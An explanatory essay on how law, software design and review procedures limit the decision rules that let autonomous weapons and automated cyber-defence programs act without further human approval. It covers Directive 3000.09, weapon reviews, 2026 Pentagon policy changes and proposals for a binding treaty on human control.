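# Legal and procedural limits on autonomous decision rules in weapons and cyber response

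## What a delegated decision rule is and where it can be limited

A delegated decision rule is an instruction, fixed in advance, that lets a machine act when stated conditions hold, without a further human decision. Armed forces put such rules into weapons that find their own targets, and network defenders put them into software that responds to intrusions. The rules appeal to both because a machine reacts faster than a person could and keeps working when nobody can reach it. But in both fields, the people responsible for the result have to decide before they know exactly what the machine will act against.

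Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. They still have no agreed definition of these weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

### The rule and the moment of decision

A delegated decision rule *R* maps sensed conditions to permitted actions. If *s* is what the sensors report at a given moment, *R(s)* is the set of actions the machine may then take. People choose *R* in advance and may not be watching when *s* arrives.

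A loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area and then strikes, might have orders to attack radars. Its rule might let it dive on the source of a signal only if its seeker matches the signal to a stored radar profile, the munition is inside a set area, and less than six hours have passed since launch. Otherwise it may only keep searching. Similarly, a program that guards a network might be allowed to block an outside computer that sends traffic matching a known attack. If the traffic continues for a minute, the program may also send commands to that computer to stop the attack there.

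Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes a munition of this kind, called Harpy. IAI's *HARPY NG Brochure* (2025) advertises it as a "fully autonomous" weapon that searches for, identifies and destroys enemy radars. It can stay over an area for up to nine hours, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Versions existed in the early 1990s. The think tank CNAS (2014) judged the technology not particularly sophisticated and thought that states could have built such a weapon decades earlier.

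A rule's triggering condition can be the output of a trained model instead of something written by hand. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz describes a munition that carries an image classifier trained on, for instance, Russian tanks. It flies to an area, turns on its seeker and looks for them. The rule has the same form as before, but a commander cannot check its condition by reading it, as he could with a list of radar frequencies.

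For any sensor, *s* is only a proxy for the facts that matter. A radar beside a block of flats can give off the same signal as a radar in a desert. A computer attacking a network may belong to a hospital and be under the control of an intruder elsewhere. The machine's permitted actions cannot depend on such differences unless it can sense them.

Delegation also makes the human decision come earlier. A soldier who guides a missile by hand decides about a particular object at roughly the moment of attack. With a delegated rule, the last necessary human decision comes at activation and covers a class of objects, a place and a period. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, attributes this to the surroundings partly triggering the use of force. People can therefore decide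 further ahead, based on assumptions about later conditions, without necessarily knowing the exact target, place or time. In nine hours, a mobile radar can drive into a village. The gap may be even longer for the network program. An administrator can switch on its rule in spring, and in autumn the rule can act against a computer that did not exist when she approved it.

So a human decision remains, and it may be a careful one. What it lacks is information about the individual case.

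### Autonomous, supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, contains definitions that are used well beyond the Pentagon. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". To engage a target is to use force against it. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning they are designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. They still count as autonomous because they need no further input to attack. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

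Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends largely on the meaning of "specific target group". The Department of Defense uses the term for a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes a general class or type, such as a model of tank. "Any radar in this box" describes a class, so a munition given that order is autonomous, even if a commander drew the box carefully.

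Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* draws on the work of the analyst Paul Scharre to compare the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile that homes in on radars. Both destroy air-defence sites. But a person directs the HARM, which then has only a short flight to find its target, while the Harpy searches and begins the attack by itself.

After launch, it can become unclear whether the operator or the weapon selected a target. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026) gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The operator selected the formation, but it no longer exists as a group. The American definition does not settle whether the swarm may now hunt for individual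 tanks that supposedly belonged to it.

A second vocabulary describes the same ground by the position of the person. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves the particular action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it acts and nobody is in a position to intervene. The Congressional Research Service pairs these phrases with the Pentagon's categories, and the pairing looks like this for the two examples:

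| Position of the person | Pentagon category | Munition told to attack radars | Program told to act against attacking computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous | Reports a radar and waits for an operator to approve the strike | Raises an alert and waits for an analyst to approve the response |
| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | Dives on the radar unless an operator stops it | Responds at once while an analyst watches and can halt it |
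| Out of the loop | Autonomous, without supervision | Dives on the radar with no operator able to intervene | Responds with no analyst watching |

The last column is an analogy, because the directive does not cover cyberspace capabilities. The table also fits weapons imperfectly. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose its target, even though nobody approves anything after launch. A single approval of a target group can also cover many strikes.

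The American directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander may exercise that judgement in deciding how, when and where to use the weapon. As Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, American policy does not require a human in the loop, although people often assume it does.

This wording may change. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days.

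### Why capability alone does not classify a weapon

The American categories depend on what the operator does, and hardly at all on how sophisticated the technology is. The Harpy therefore counts as autonomous despite its modest technology, while a far more advanced drone may not. Anduril, an American arms company, makes the Altius, a drone that can recognise and track targets and coordinate with others in a swarm. According to Just Security, it could carry out a whole mission by itself. But in 2023 the company's chief executive said that once the drone has found a possible target, an operator must make the final decision to attack or abort. If that account is right, the Altius can act alone but works as a semi-autonomous weapon because people have chosen to run it that way.

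Other makers advertise a choice between autonomous operation and human control. On its product page for the Mini Harpy, a smaller relative of the Harpy, IAI lists the weapon as both fully autonomous and "MITL", for man in the loop. The company also told Janes, a defence publisher, that operators keep control until the last moment and can stop an attack at any stage. An outsider can therefore infer very little from the product's name about how much a given army delegates to it. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) reports that many current loitering munitions need an operator's approval before each strike. Claims of autonomy and claims of human control both deserve some caution, since manufacturers have reasons to advertise autonomy to one buyer and control to another.

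Even after an attack, it can be unclear whether a weapon acted autonomously. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible autonomous use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone, against supply convoys and retreating troops in Libya. Some analysts concluded that it had operated as a fully autonomous weapon because it apparently attacked without a data link to its operator. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the strikes.

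A limit on delegation is harder to remove when it is built into a machine's software than when it exists only in standing orders. If the software cannot go from detection to attack without an approval, removing that step takes engineering work and new tests, whereas a new order can replace a standing one in an afternoon. The Department of Defense partly allows for this when it decides which weapons need senior approval, by treating a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous.

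### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, and lawyers generally regard them as customary law too, which binds all parties to a conflict. Boulanin and colleagues set out these rules, but what the rules require of a commander who will not see the final target must partly be inferred.

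The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to attack only combatants and military objectives, not civilian objects or civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting. A commander who will not see the final target needs good grounds, before launch, to expect that anything in the area matching the stored profile will be a military objective.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The commander must make that comparison for every place where the munition might strike a radar, and must narrow the area or the period if an attack in any of those places would be disproportionate.

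The principle of precaution requires those who plan or carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that minimise civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Before launch, the commander must therefore do most of the checking and ask whether anyone will still be able to call the munition back.

The network program falls under these rules only if its actions form part of an armed conflict. Most intrusions happen outside armed conflict, where other law applies, including the law on countermeasures. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take, under certain conditions, to make another state stop breaching international law.

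### Legal, design and procedural limits

The rules just described are legal limits on what people may order. They bind states, commanders and operators, and so constrain the munition only indirectly. Some legal limits concern the weapon itself. A weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective is unlawful in all circumstances, and Boulanin and colleagues conclude that using one whose behaviour and effects people cannot sufficiently foresee would most likely be unlawful as well. Legal limits cover situations that no engineer thought of, but courts and investigators usually enforce them after the event, and only if they can trace what happened to a person or a state.

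Design limits restrict what the software can do. Engineers can give a rule an operating envelope, which bounds the target type, area, time and number of actions. They can also vary the permission state, which is the set of actions the software may take at a given moment without new human input. For example, the radar munition may be allowed to search on the way to its area but strike only inside it. American policy already requires something similar: a weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator.

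The number of actions a rule can take deserves more attention than it usually gets. A munition that destroys itself in its attack can strike only once, but a program can apply the same rule to ten thousand computers in a minute, repeating any mistake in the rule's condition unless somebody has capped the number of actions. A design limit works at the moment of action, when no lawyer is present, but it depends on the sensors. For example, a geographic boundary gives little protection if an enemy can falsify the munition's reading of its own position.

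Procedural limits specify who must review, approve and monitor a decision rule. They include weapon reviews (a state's legal check of a new weapon before use), operator training and, in the United States, review by senior officials before development and fielding. For the network program, a procedure might require a second engineer to approve any new automatic action and an analyst to check the log every morning. These limits are quick to adopt and easy to change, but they depend on people's willingness to follow them under pressure.

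These limits depend on one another. The legal duty to cancel an attack has no effect after launch if the designers gave the munition no radio link. The legal and administrative category of some homing missiles depends on how crews fire them. These missiles lock on to a target only after launch, but the Department of Defense still classes them as semi-autonomous because crews follow tactics that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in front of the seeker when it switches on.

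Lawyers and governments disagree about which limits to rely on most, partly because they read existing law differently. Some read humanitarian law as regulating effects, so that armed forces may use any mix of people and machines as long as the expected results are lawful. Others think it also requires people to make certain evaluations themselves. Boulanin and colleagues found that the law does not specify in general how much human involvement it requires.

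Some argue that states can keep delegated rules lawful by applying existing law faithfully and conducting national reviews of each weapon before use. Others want states to agree on new, binding law that sets how much influence people must keep over the use of force. A third group would build the limits into the system, arguing that a restriction works only if the software cannot violate it, whatever orders are given.

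## The view that existing law and national review are enough

The United States holds that existing law limits delegated decision rules well enough, provided each state checks its own weapons before using them. Two lawyers at the US Naval War College, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), wrote an early defence of this position in *Out of the Loop*. They were responding to a 2012 call by the campaign group Human Rights Watch for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and concluded that a ban was "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense".

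### The case against a new rule

The argument starts from the premise that the law binds the officer who launches a munition over a town, not the munition itself. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that even a fully autonomous system depends on people, because somebody programs its parameters and somebody decides to use it in a particular place. On this reading, delegation changes when people decide but not what their duties are. Existing law already forbids an officer to use a rule in an area where she cannot foresee well enough what it will do, so no new treaty is needed to prohibit that use.

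Lawyers also distinguish a weapon that is unlawful in itself from the unlawful use of a lawful weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher expect existing law to forbid some conceivable autonomous weapons, severely restrict others, and allow the rest unless they are misused. For example, a radar-seeking munition may be lawful against air-defence sites in a desert but unlawful over a city with a civil airport. A ban would rule out the lawful use in the desert and add nothing in the city, where the attack is already unlawful.

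Holders of this view also worry that a fixed rule requiring human approval could make some defences too slow. Suppose a ship's radar first detects a missile 21 kilometres away, flying at 700 metres a second, so that it arrives in 30 seconds. If four such missiles come together and the crew needs ten seconds to confirm each one, the confirmations alone take 40 seconds. Navies therefore let guns such as the American Phalanx fire by themselves at incoming missiles that match a set speed and altitude.

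Schmitt and Thurnher gave further military reasons. A drone that depends on its operator stops working when an enemy cuts the link, and it needs many staff. By one estimate they cite, a single Predator drone requires at least 55 people. They also expected a force that waited for approvals to lose the initiative to an enemy that did not.

The claim that machines may be more accurate needs qualifying, because a person who must approve each strike can only block strikes the machine proposes, some wrong and some right. Apart from the delay it causes, approval cannot add wrong strikes. An approval rule would therefore endanger people mainly where it held up a defensive shot or pushed an army back to a cruder method, such as shelling a whole wood because a munition is not allowed to search it for a tank. Schmitt and Thurnher warn similarly that a ban could forfeit weapons that would harm fewer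 civilians than the alternatives. Testing would have to establish whether a given weapon would do so, since legal argument cannot.

They called a ban premature because no such weapon had gone beyond the design stage, but the Harpy had by then existed for about twenty years. This mistake doesn't defeat the legal argument, but the argument does require someone to know before launch what the weapon will do. Weapon reviews are supposed to provide that knowledge.

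### Weapon reviews and software that changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires any party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each government chooses its own procedure for this legal review and does not have to publish the result, and no international body checks the work. The United States never joined the protocol, but its Department of Defense requires a legal review whenever one of the department's branches buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

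A reviewer assessing the radar munition would first ask whether any treaty bans weapons of that type, then whether it causes unnecessary suffering by its nature and whether crews can direct it at a specific military objective. If it passed, she would consider how the army expects to use it. If trials showed that the seeker mistakes an old model of air-traffic radar for a military one, she could approve the munition on condition that crews keep it away from civil airports, and engineers could write that condition into the operating envelope. The commander would still decide on each attack, using the review's tested account of what the rule does.

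That account can go out of date. An artillery shell that passed review in 1990 is still much the same shell, whereas a program may differ from last month's version. An update replaces the rule *R* that the reviewer examined with a new rule *R′*. If engineers add one frequency to a written list of radars, a lawyer can read the difference. But if they retrain an image classifier on new pictures, *R′* may respond differently to some sensor readings in ways nobody intended. Nobody can find those readings by looking through the code, so engineers have to test again.

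Testing a rule properly takes many trials. If a rule errs with probability *p* at each encounter, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an error rate of one in a thousand, this chance falls below 5% only after about 3,000 trials, so testers need about that many trials without an error to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower. Strictly speaking, earlier trials do not count for a retrained classifier, so monthly updates would require 36,000 error-free trials a year. Simulation can supply that many trials at low cost, but then the confidence depends on how closely the simulation resembles the battlefield.

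The munition's surroundings can change too. If an enemy starts putting cheap transmitters on school roofs to imitate military radars, the evidence used to approve the munition no longer applies, even though its code has not changed.

Defenders of national review can answer that a substantially modified weapon counts as a new one and needs a new review. This works for a new type of target or a new recognition model, but less well when twenty small updates, none of them substantial alone, together produce a rule that no lawyer has examined.

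### Directive 3000.09, step by step

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons shows in unusual detail what national review can involve. The 2023 version, which replaced one from 2012, covers lethal and non-lethal weapons from design and testing to use in the field.

The Department of Defense directive excludes mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities and any system that is not a weapon. Because cyberspace capabilities are excluded, the directive does not cover a program that acts against attacking computers, however much authority its owner has delegated to it.

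The directive's central standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the glossary does not define "appropriate". A crew under missile attack and a crew hunting vehicles near a town can therefore exercise different levels of judgment and both comply. Defenders of the directive value this flexibility, while a critic can object that it gives an officer little to measure a design against.

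The text is more specific about controls, requiring that trained operators be able to see which actions they must perform and which the system will. The system must report its status, and operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement.

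Developers must then test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. They must also plan for failures caused by jamming, decoys, faulty code and degraded communications. Under the directive, minimising failures means keeping unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job, not avoiding all risk by never attacking.

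The directive also requires engineers to check that any software change made after initial operational testing has not degraded critical safety features. Their tests must identify new operating states, such as "searching" or "attacking". A table called the state transition matrix records how the system can move from one state to another. If an update lets the radar munition go straight from searching to attacking, without first confirming its position, that table changes, and the Pentagon's testing director may order new tests of the whole system. This procedure comes close to checking a permission state directly.

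At the same time, the department requires tests to show, before a weapon is fielded, that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This requirement has a good safety reason, but it also means that the owners of any weapon that passes can soon turn it into a slightly different weapon.

The senior review adds to these requirements. Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding.

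| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that controls, doctrine and training allow it |
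| Behaviour | The weapon should finish its attacks within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask; the design accounts for risks to non-targets | A monitoring regime can detect changes in surroundings, data and use that might cause failures |
| Testing | Adequate plans exist | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions |
| Law | A preliminary legal review exists | A completed legal review exists |

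A previously approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The directive gives no measure of "substantially". A department-wide working group can advise a military service that asks whether its weapon needs review.

Many weapons never reach the three officials. The directive exempts four groups:

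- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect bases, ships and vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, so long as they target objects and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, with the same restriction on targets;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming.

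Phalanx fits the second group, as would a supervised gun that shoots down drones over a barracks. The same gun would need senior approval if it also had a mode for firing by itself at people near the fence. The exempt weapons still need a legal review and the usual approvals for buying equipment, and commanders need senior approval before using them outside the exempted roles.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews. The waiver paragraph does not define urgency or set an expiry date. A separate part of the directive requires a legal review, so that duty appears to remain in force after a waiver.

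### The order to rewrite the directive

The executive branch made all of this policy and can change it. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered on 5 June that the directive be rewritten within 90 days and reviewed every year. The update has to fit the memorandum's general policy, which requires agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and requires systems to be reliable and controllable. Controllability here means the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A weapon with a person on the loop could meet that definition without anyone approving its individual attacks.

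The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December 2026, which leaves the 2023 text as the latest public version. In July, Just Security argued for updating the definitions and keeping the structure.

The Pentagon may also change its approach in documents that the public does not see. In April 2026 it approved new targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg reporters later read the document, and their story on NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a planned shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also states that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, while acknowledging serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop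 for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Even if this accurately describes current practice, the department could change that practice without violating the directive, which does not require a human in the loop.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, introduces Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* by describing the memorandum as placing accountability for AI within the military chain of command and not with external regulators. This is a pure form of the existing-law position, in which commanders answer to their superiors for what they order. The White House text also states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. The privacy organisation EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential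 Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), objects that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

Defenders of this view can reply that policy should change with the technology, and that no memorandum can repeal the law of armed conflict. Both points are right, but that law requires foreseeability only in general terms. The requirements for testing, interface standards and approval by senior officials come from the directive, and they can be dropped unless Congress puts them into statute, as some pending bills would partly do.

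### What auditors found in ten AI projects

National review also depends on people carrying it out. On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a review of how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. In 2021 the department set out six tenets, which stress oversight, verification and monitoring.

Auditors surveyed ten officials about ten of the department's more than 300 projects, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, published by KJZZ. The projects included tools that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. Most officials reported taking at least initial steps towards the responsible AI tenets. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. Four said their project's requirements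 were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

Reviews are meant to find risks, so the six reports of risk are not worrying in themselves. It is more worrying that three officials did not know about monitoring. If software and surroundings keep changing after approval, reviewers need monitoring to learn when the approval is no longer justified.

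Understaffing seems to be part of a wider weakness in the department's oversight of AI. The division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's implementation plan were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During that gap, officials in four parts of the department told the auditors, they had implementation problems that closer collaboration could have eased.

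Directive 3000.09 requires the AI in weapons to be consistent with that same plan, and the three senior officials must verify that it is before fielding. They can still sign when nearly half of the plan's efforts are unfinished, but part of the standard they must apply is missing.

ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the Pentagon accepted both of the GAO's main recommendations, a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. A GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon had carried out neither by 22 October. Officials had earlier told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being reorganised.

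Defenders of the present system can fairly reply that ten selected projects cannot represent 300, and that some were at an early stage, when a project might reasonably have no monitoring plan yet. They can also point out that the auditors asked about AI projects in general, so the figures do not measure how well the senior review of autonomous weapons works. The reported answers did not show that any project was unlawful. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets came from a memo, not a department instruction.

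Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has given a bolder reply. In a January 2026 speech quoted by KJZZ, he said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". It is reasonable for a defence secretary to weigh the risks of delay against the risks of error, but those who consider national review enough are assuming that somebody will sometimes choose delay.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that service members must understand the limits of AI systems because they will decide when to deploy them. He thought the staffing shortfall could make it harder to build this knowledge. If the law works by binding commanders, it works badly when they don't know the software's likely mistakes.

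### Legal reviews in ten days

Drones have increasingly appeared over American bases, and on 28 September 2026 Hegseth put his preference for speed into an order on defence against them, which the military calls "counter-UAS". Legal reviews of such weapons should finish within ten days of the reviewer receiving the required information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The Pentagon's announcement, in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, has the softer wording "generally within 10 days".

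Other parts of the order also favor quick approval. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. When tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim approvals while the paperwork continues. An official who refuses a request must give a signed explanation, which goes to a joint task force set up to speed counter-drone work. If an official has not answered after 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office.

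Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that Hegseth also told officials to treat delay as an operational risk. A corrected version of the directive followed on 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it tells senior officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". It also removes a deputy general counsel from the process, and completed legal reviews now reach the department's General Counsel through the task force's own legal adviser.

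The order has shifted a reviewer's incentives towards approval, though a good lawyer will still refuse when necessary. If she refuses, she has to explain herself to an organisation whose job is to get counter-drone systems into use, and her refusal is recorded as a risk. The published accounts describe no comparable burden for a reviewer who wrongly approves a system.

The order is less drastic than the deadline alone suggests. The deadline runs only from when the reviewer has the information she needs, so a demanding reviewer can insist on proper test data first. Many counter-drone systems jam or intercept uncrewed machines. This raises fewer questions under the law on attacks than a munition that hunts vehicles, although falling debris and jammed civilian signals can still hurt people. Sharing a sound review among services saves work without lowering the standard. The Pentagon also stressed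 that the order neither authorises violations of law nor changes the rules on when troops may use these systems.

Even so, the ten-day deadline applies to some systems that get few other checks. A supervised system that shoots down drones over an occupied base is exempt from the senior review under Directive 3000.09. The services still have to test it, but the legal review may be the only time before fielding when a lawyer has to ask what else the system might mistake for a drone. Ten days is probably enough to review a jammer that resembles earlier ones, but for a gun guided by a newly trained classifier, it is enough only if engineers have already done the long testing and the lawyer can understand their results.

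### Reviewing the software instead of the weapon

Under Hegseth's order, systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, do not need extensive legal review. This makes sense when a sensor only informs a person, but less sense when its output determines whether a gun fires. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has argued that the unit of review should be the targeting software rather than the single weapon.

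The directive's categories show why someone might want that. Imagine a program that picks out vehicles in drone footage and passes them to operators, who approve strikes by four different missiles. Each missile engages only targets that an operator has selected, so each counts as semi-autonomous and is exempt from the senior review. The department may also treat the program as outside the directive because it is not a weapon system. Yet if a retrained version mistakes farm trucks for rocket launchers, the error affects strikes by all four missiles at once. Separate reviews of the missiles could miss this kind of error, whereas a review of the program would test for it and would have to be repeated when the model changed.

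The Pentagon is building such systems. In June, its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, announced an "interoperable network of AI agents" to give commanders faster information for battle management and targeting, NDTV reports. He said human judgement would stay at the centre of every targeting decision.

One reply is that the consequences of software depend on how it is used. The same false match may turn a camera towards a truck or send a large bomb at it, and a lawyer cannot judge likely harm to civilians without knowing the warhead, the place and how crews will use the output. A review of software alone would leave out much of what the law requires reviewers to consider. It may be better to review the program once to find its errors, and then review each pairing of program and weapon to assess what those errors would do.

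Those who think existing law is enough could accept this without changing their position. Article 36 applies to a "means or method of warfare" as well as a weapon, and a government could read those words to include targeting software without waiting for a treaty. The practical obstacle is staffing, because every significant update would need lawyers and testers who understand trained models, and the Pentagon had not filled even the ten responsible-AI posts it had authorised.

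## The view that human control must be a binding rule

A defence ministry can shorten its weapon reviews, waive some of them or rewrite the policy behind them without asking other states. Austria has given this as a reason for a treaty. Its delegate warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the application of international law, speaking at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that is transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

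The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as a guardian of humanitarian law, wants binding rules on autonomous weapons. So do Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International called for a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) before the weapons become "entrenched in military practice" (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) put a similar proposal to the convention's review conference in November, according to Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟*. The conference instead gave an expert group two years to write an instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding.

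### What a treaty would ban and what it would restrict

The proposal would ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest. The ICRC would ban unpredictable systems and those that directly target humans, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. Stop Killer Robots would ban systems that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

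The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) sets out the legal wording. For unpredictable systems, it supports a draft paragraph that prohibits using a weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires. This mostly restates existing law, but the ban on targeting people would be new. It covers developing and using any system "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans those mines. A munition that recognises tanks falls outside the ban, even though a tank has a crew, because the tank triggers it rather than the people inside.

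All other autonomous weapons would face limits on their targets, the area they operate in and the time they stay active, and people would need an effective way to deactivate them. The target limit would allow attacks only on "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Humanitarian law also lets armed forces attack objects that become military objectives through their location, purpose or use, such as a bridge on a supply route. The ICRC would bar autonomous weapons from attacking these objects because their status can change. Its example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying only civilians before the strike.

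Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) supports further measures from the expert group's drafts. These include limits on the scale and number of engagements, oversight by a responsible chain of command, and an assurance that only a human can change the system's targets and mission.

Applied to some examples, the ICRC's version would work like this:

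| Delegated rule | Result |
|---|---|
| A ship's gun fires at incoming missiles | Allowed within limits |
| A munition searches an area for military radars | Allowed within limits on area and time, if people can deactivate it |
| A munition searches for buses that carry troops | Not allowed, because a bus is not a military objective by nature |
| A gun fires at anyone who approaches a fence | Banned, because people trigger it |
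| A munition's recognition model keeps changing after launch | Banned if users cannot anticipate and limit its effects |

So the treaty would not ban the Harpy or the Phalanx. Its limits on area and time resemble what the Pentagon already requires of its own weapons. The main disagreement with those who think existing law is enough is over the ban on targeting people and the restriction to targets that are military objectives by nature, because both would forbid some attacks that are now lawful.

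The ICRC can hardly envisage a realistic combat situation in which an autonomous weapon that targets people would not risk serious violations of the law. The risk remains even on an evacuated strip of front line where there are no civilians, it argues, because the law also protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A soldier crawling forward to surrender can look much like one crawling forward to attack. The ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of such weapons, however armies use them at first.

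### Judging proportionality without knowing the target

The first argument for a binding rule is that whether an attack is proportionate depends on where and when the weapon strikes, which a commander may not know at launch. The ICRC (2026) holds in a position paper that proportionality, like distinction and precaution, presupposes human judgement about the specific context. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) adds that people judge proportionality by values and by their reading of a situation, not by numbers, and concludes that at least some human control is indispensable.

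Suppose a commander is deciding whether to launch a munition at a mobile radar that could be in any of ten places, all equally likely. A strike would harm no civilians in nine of them, but would kill about 20 in the tenth, which is beside a clinic. A one-in-ten chance of killing 20 civilians gives an expected harm of about two deaths. If the commander weighs the radar's value against two deaths, she may well launch. If she knew the radar was beside the clinic, she would have to weigh its value against 20 deaths and might have to hold fire.

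Averaging can therefore hide a strike that nobody would order knowingly. The remedy in this case is to exclude the clinic from the operating envelope. That works as long as the commander knows about the clinic and it remains the only such place. Over nine hours and a wide area, families may take shelter in a barn that was empty at launch.

One reply is that bombardment has long separated decisions from their effects. A gunner who shells a crossroads 30 kilometres away does not see who is standing there, and a cruise missile may fly for more than an hour. In an expert group debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Singapore's delegate made the related point that the legal standard is based on expected effects and does not require perfect prediction.

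This reply refutes any claim that a commander must see her target. It is a less convincing defence of long searches, because the gunner has at least chosen the crossroads and can find out what stands next to it, and his shell arrives in about a minute. A commander who launches a searching munition may leave the object, the place and the time all undecided.

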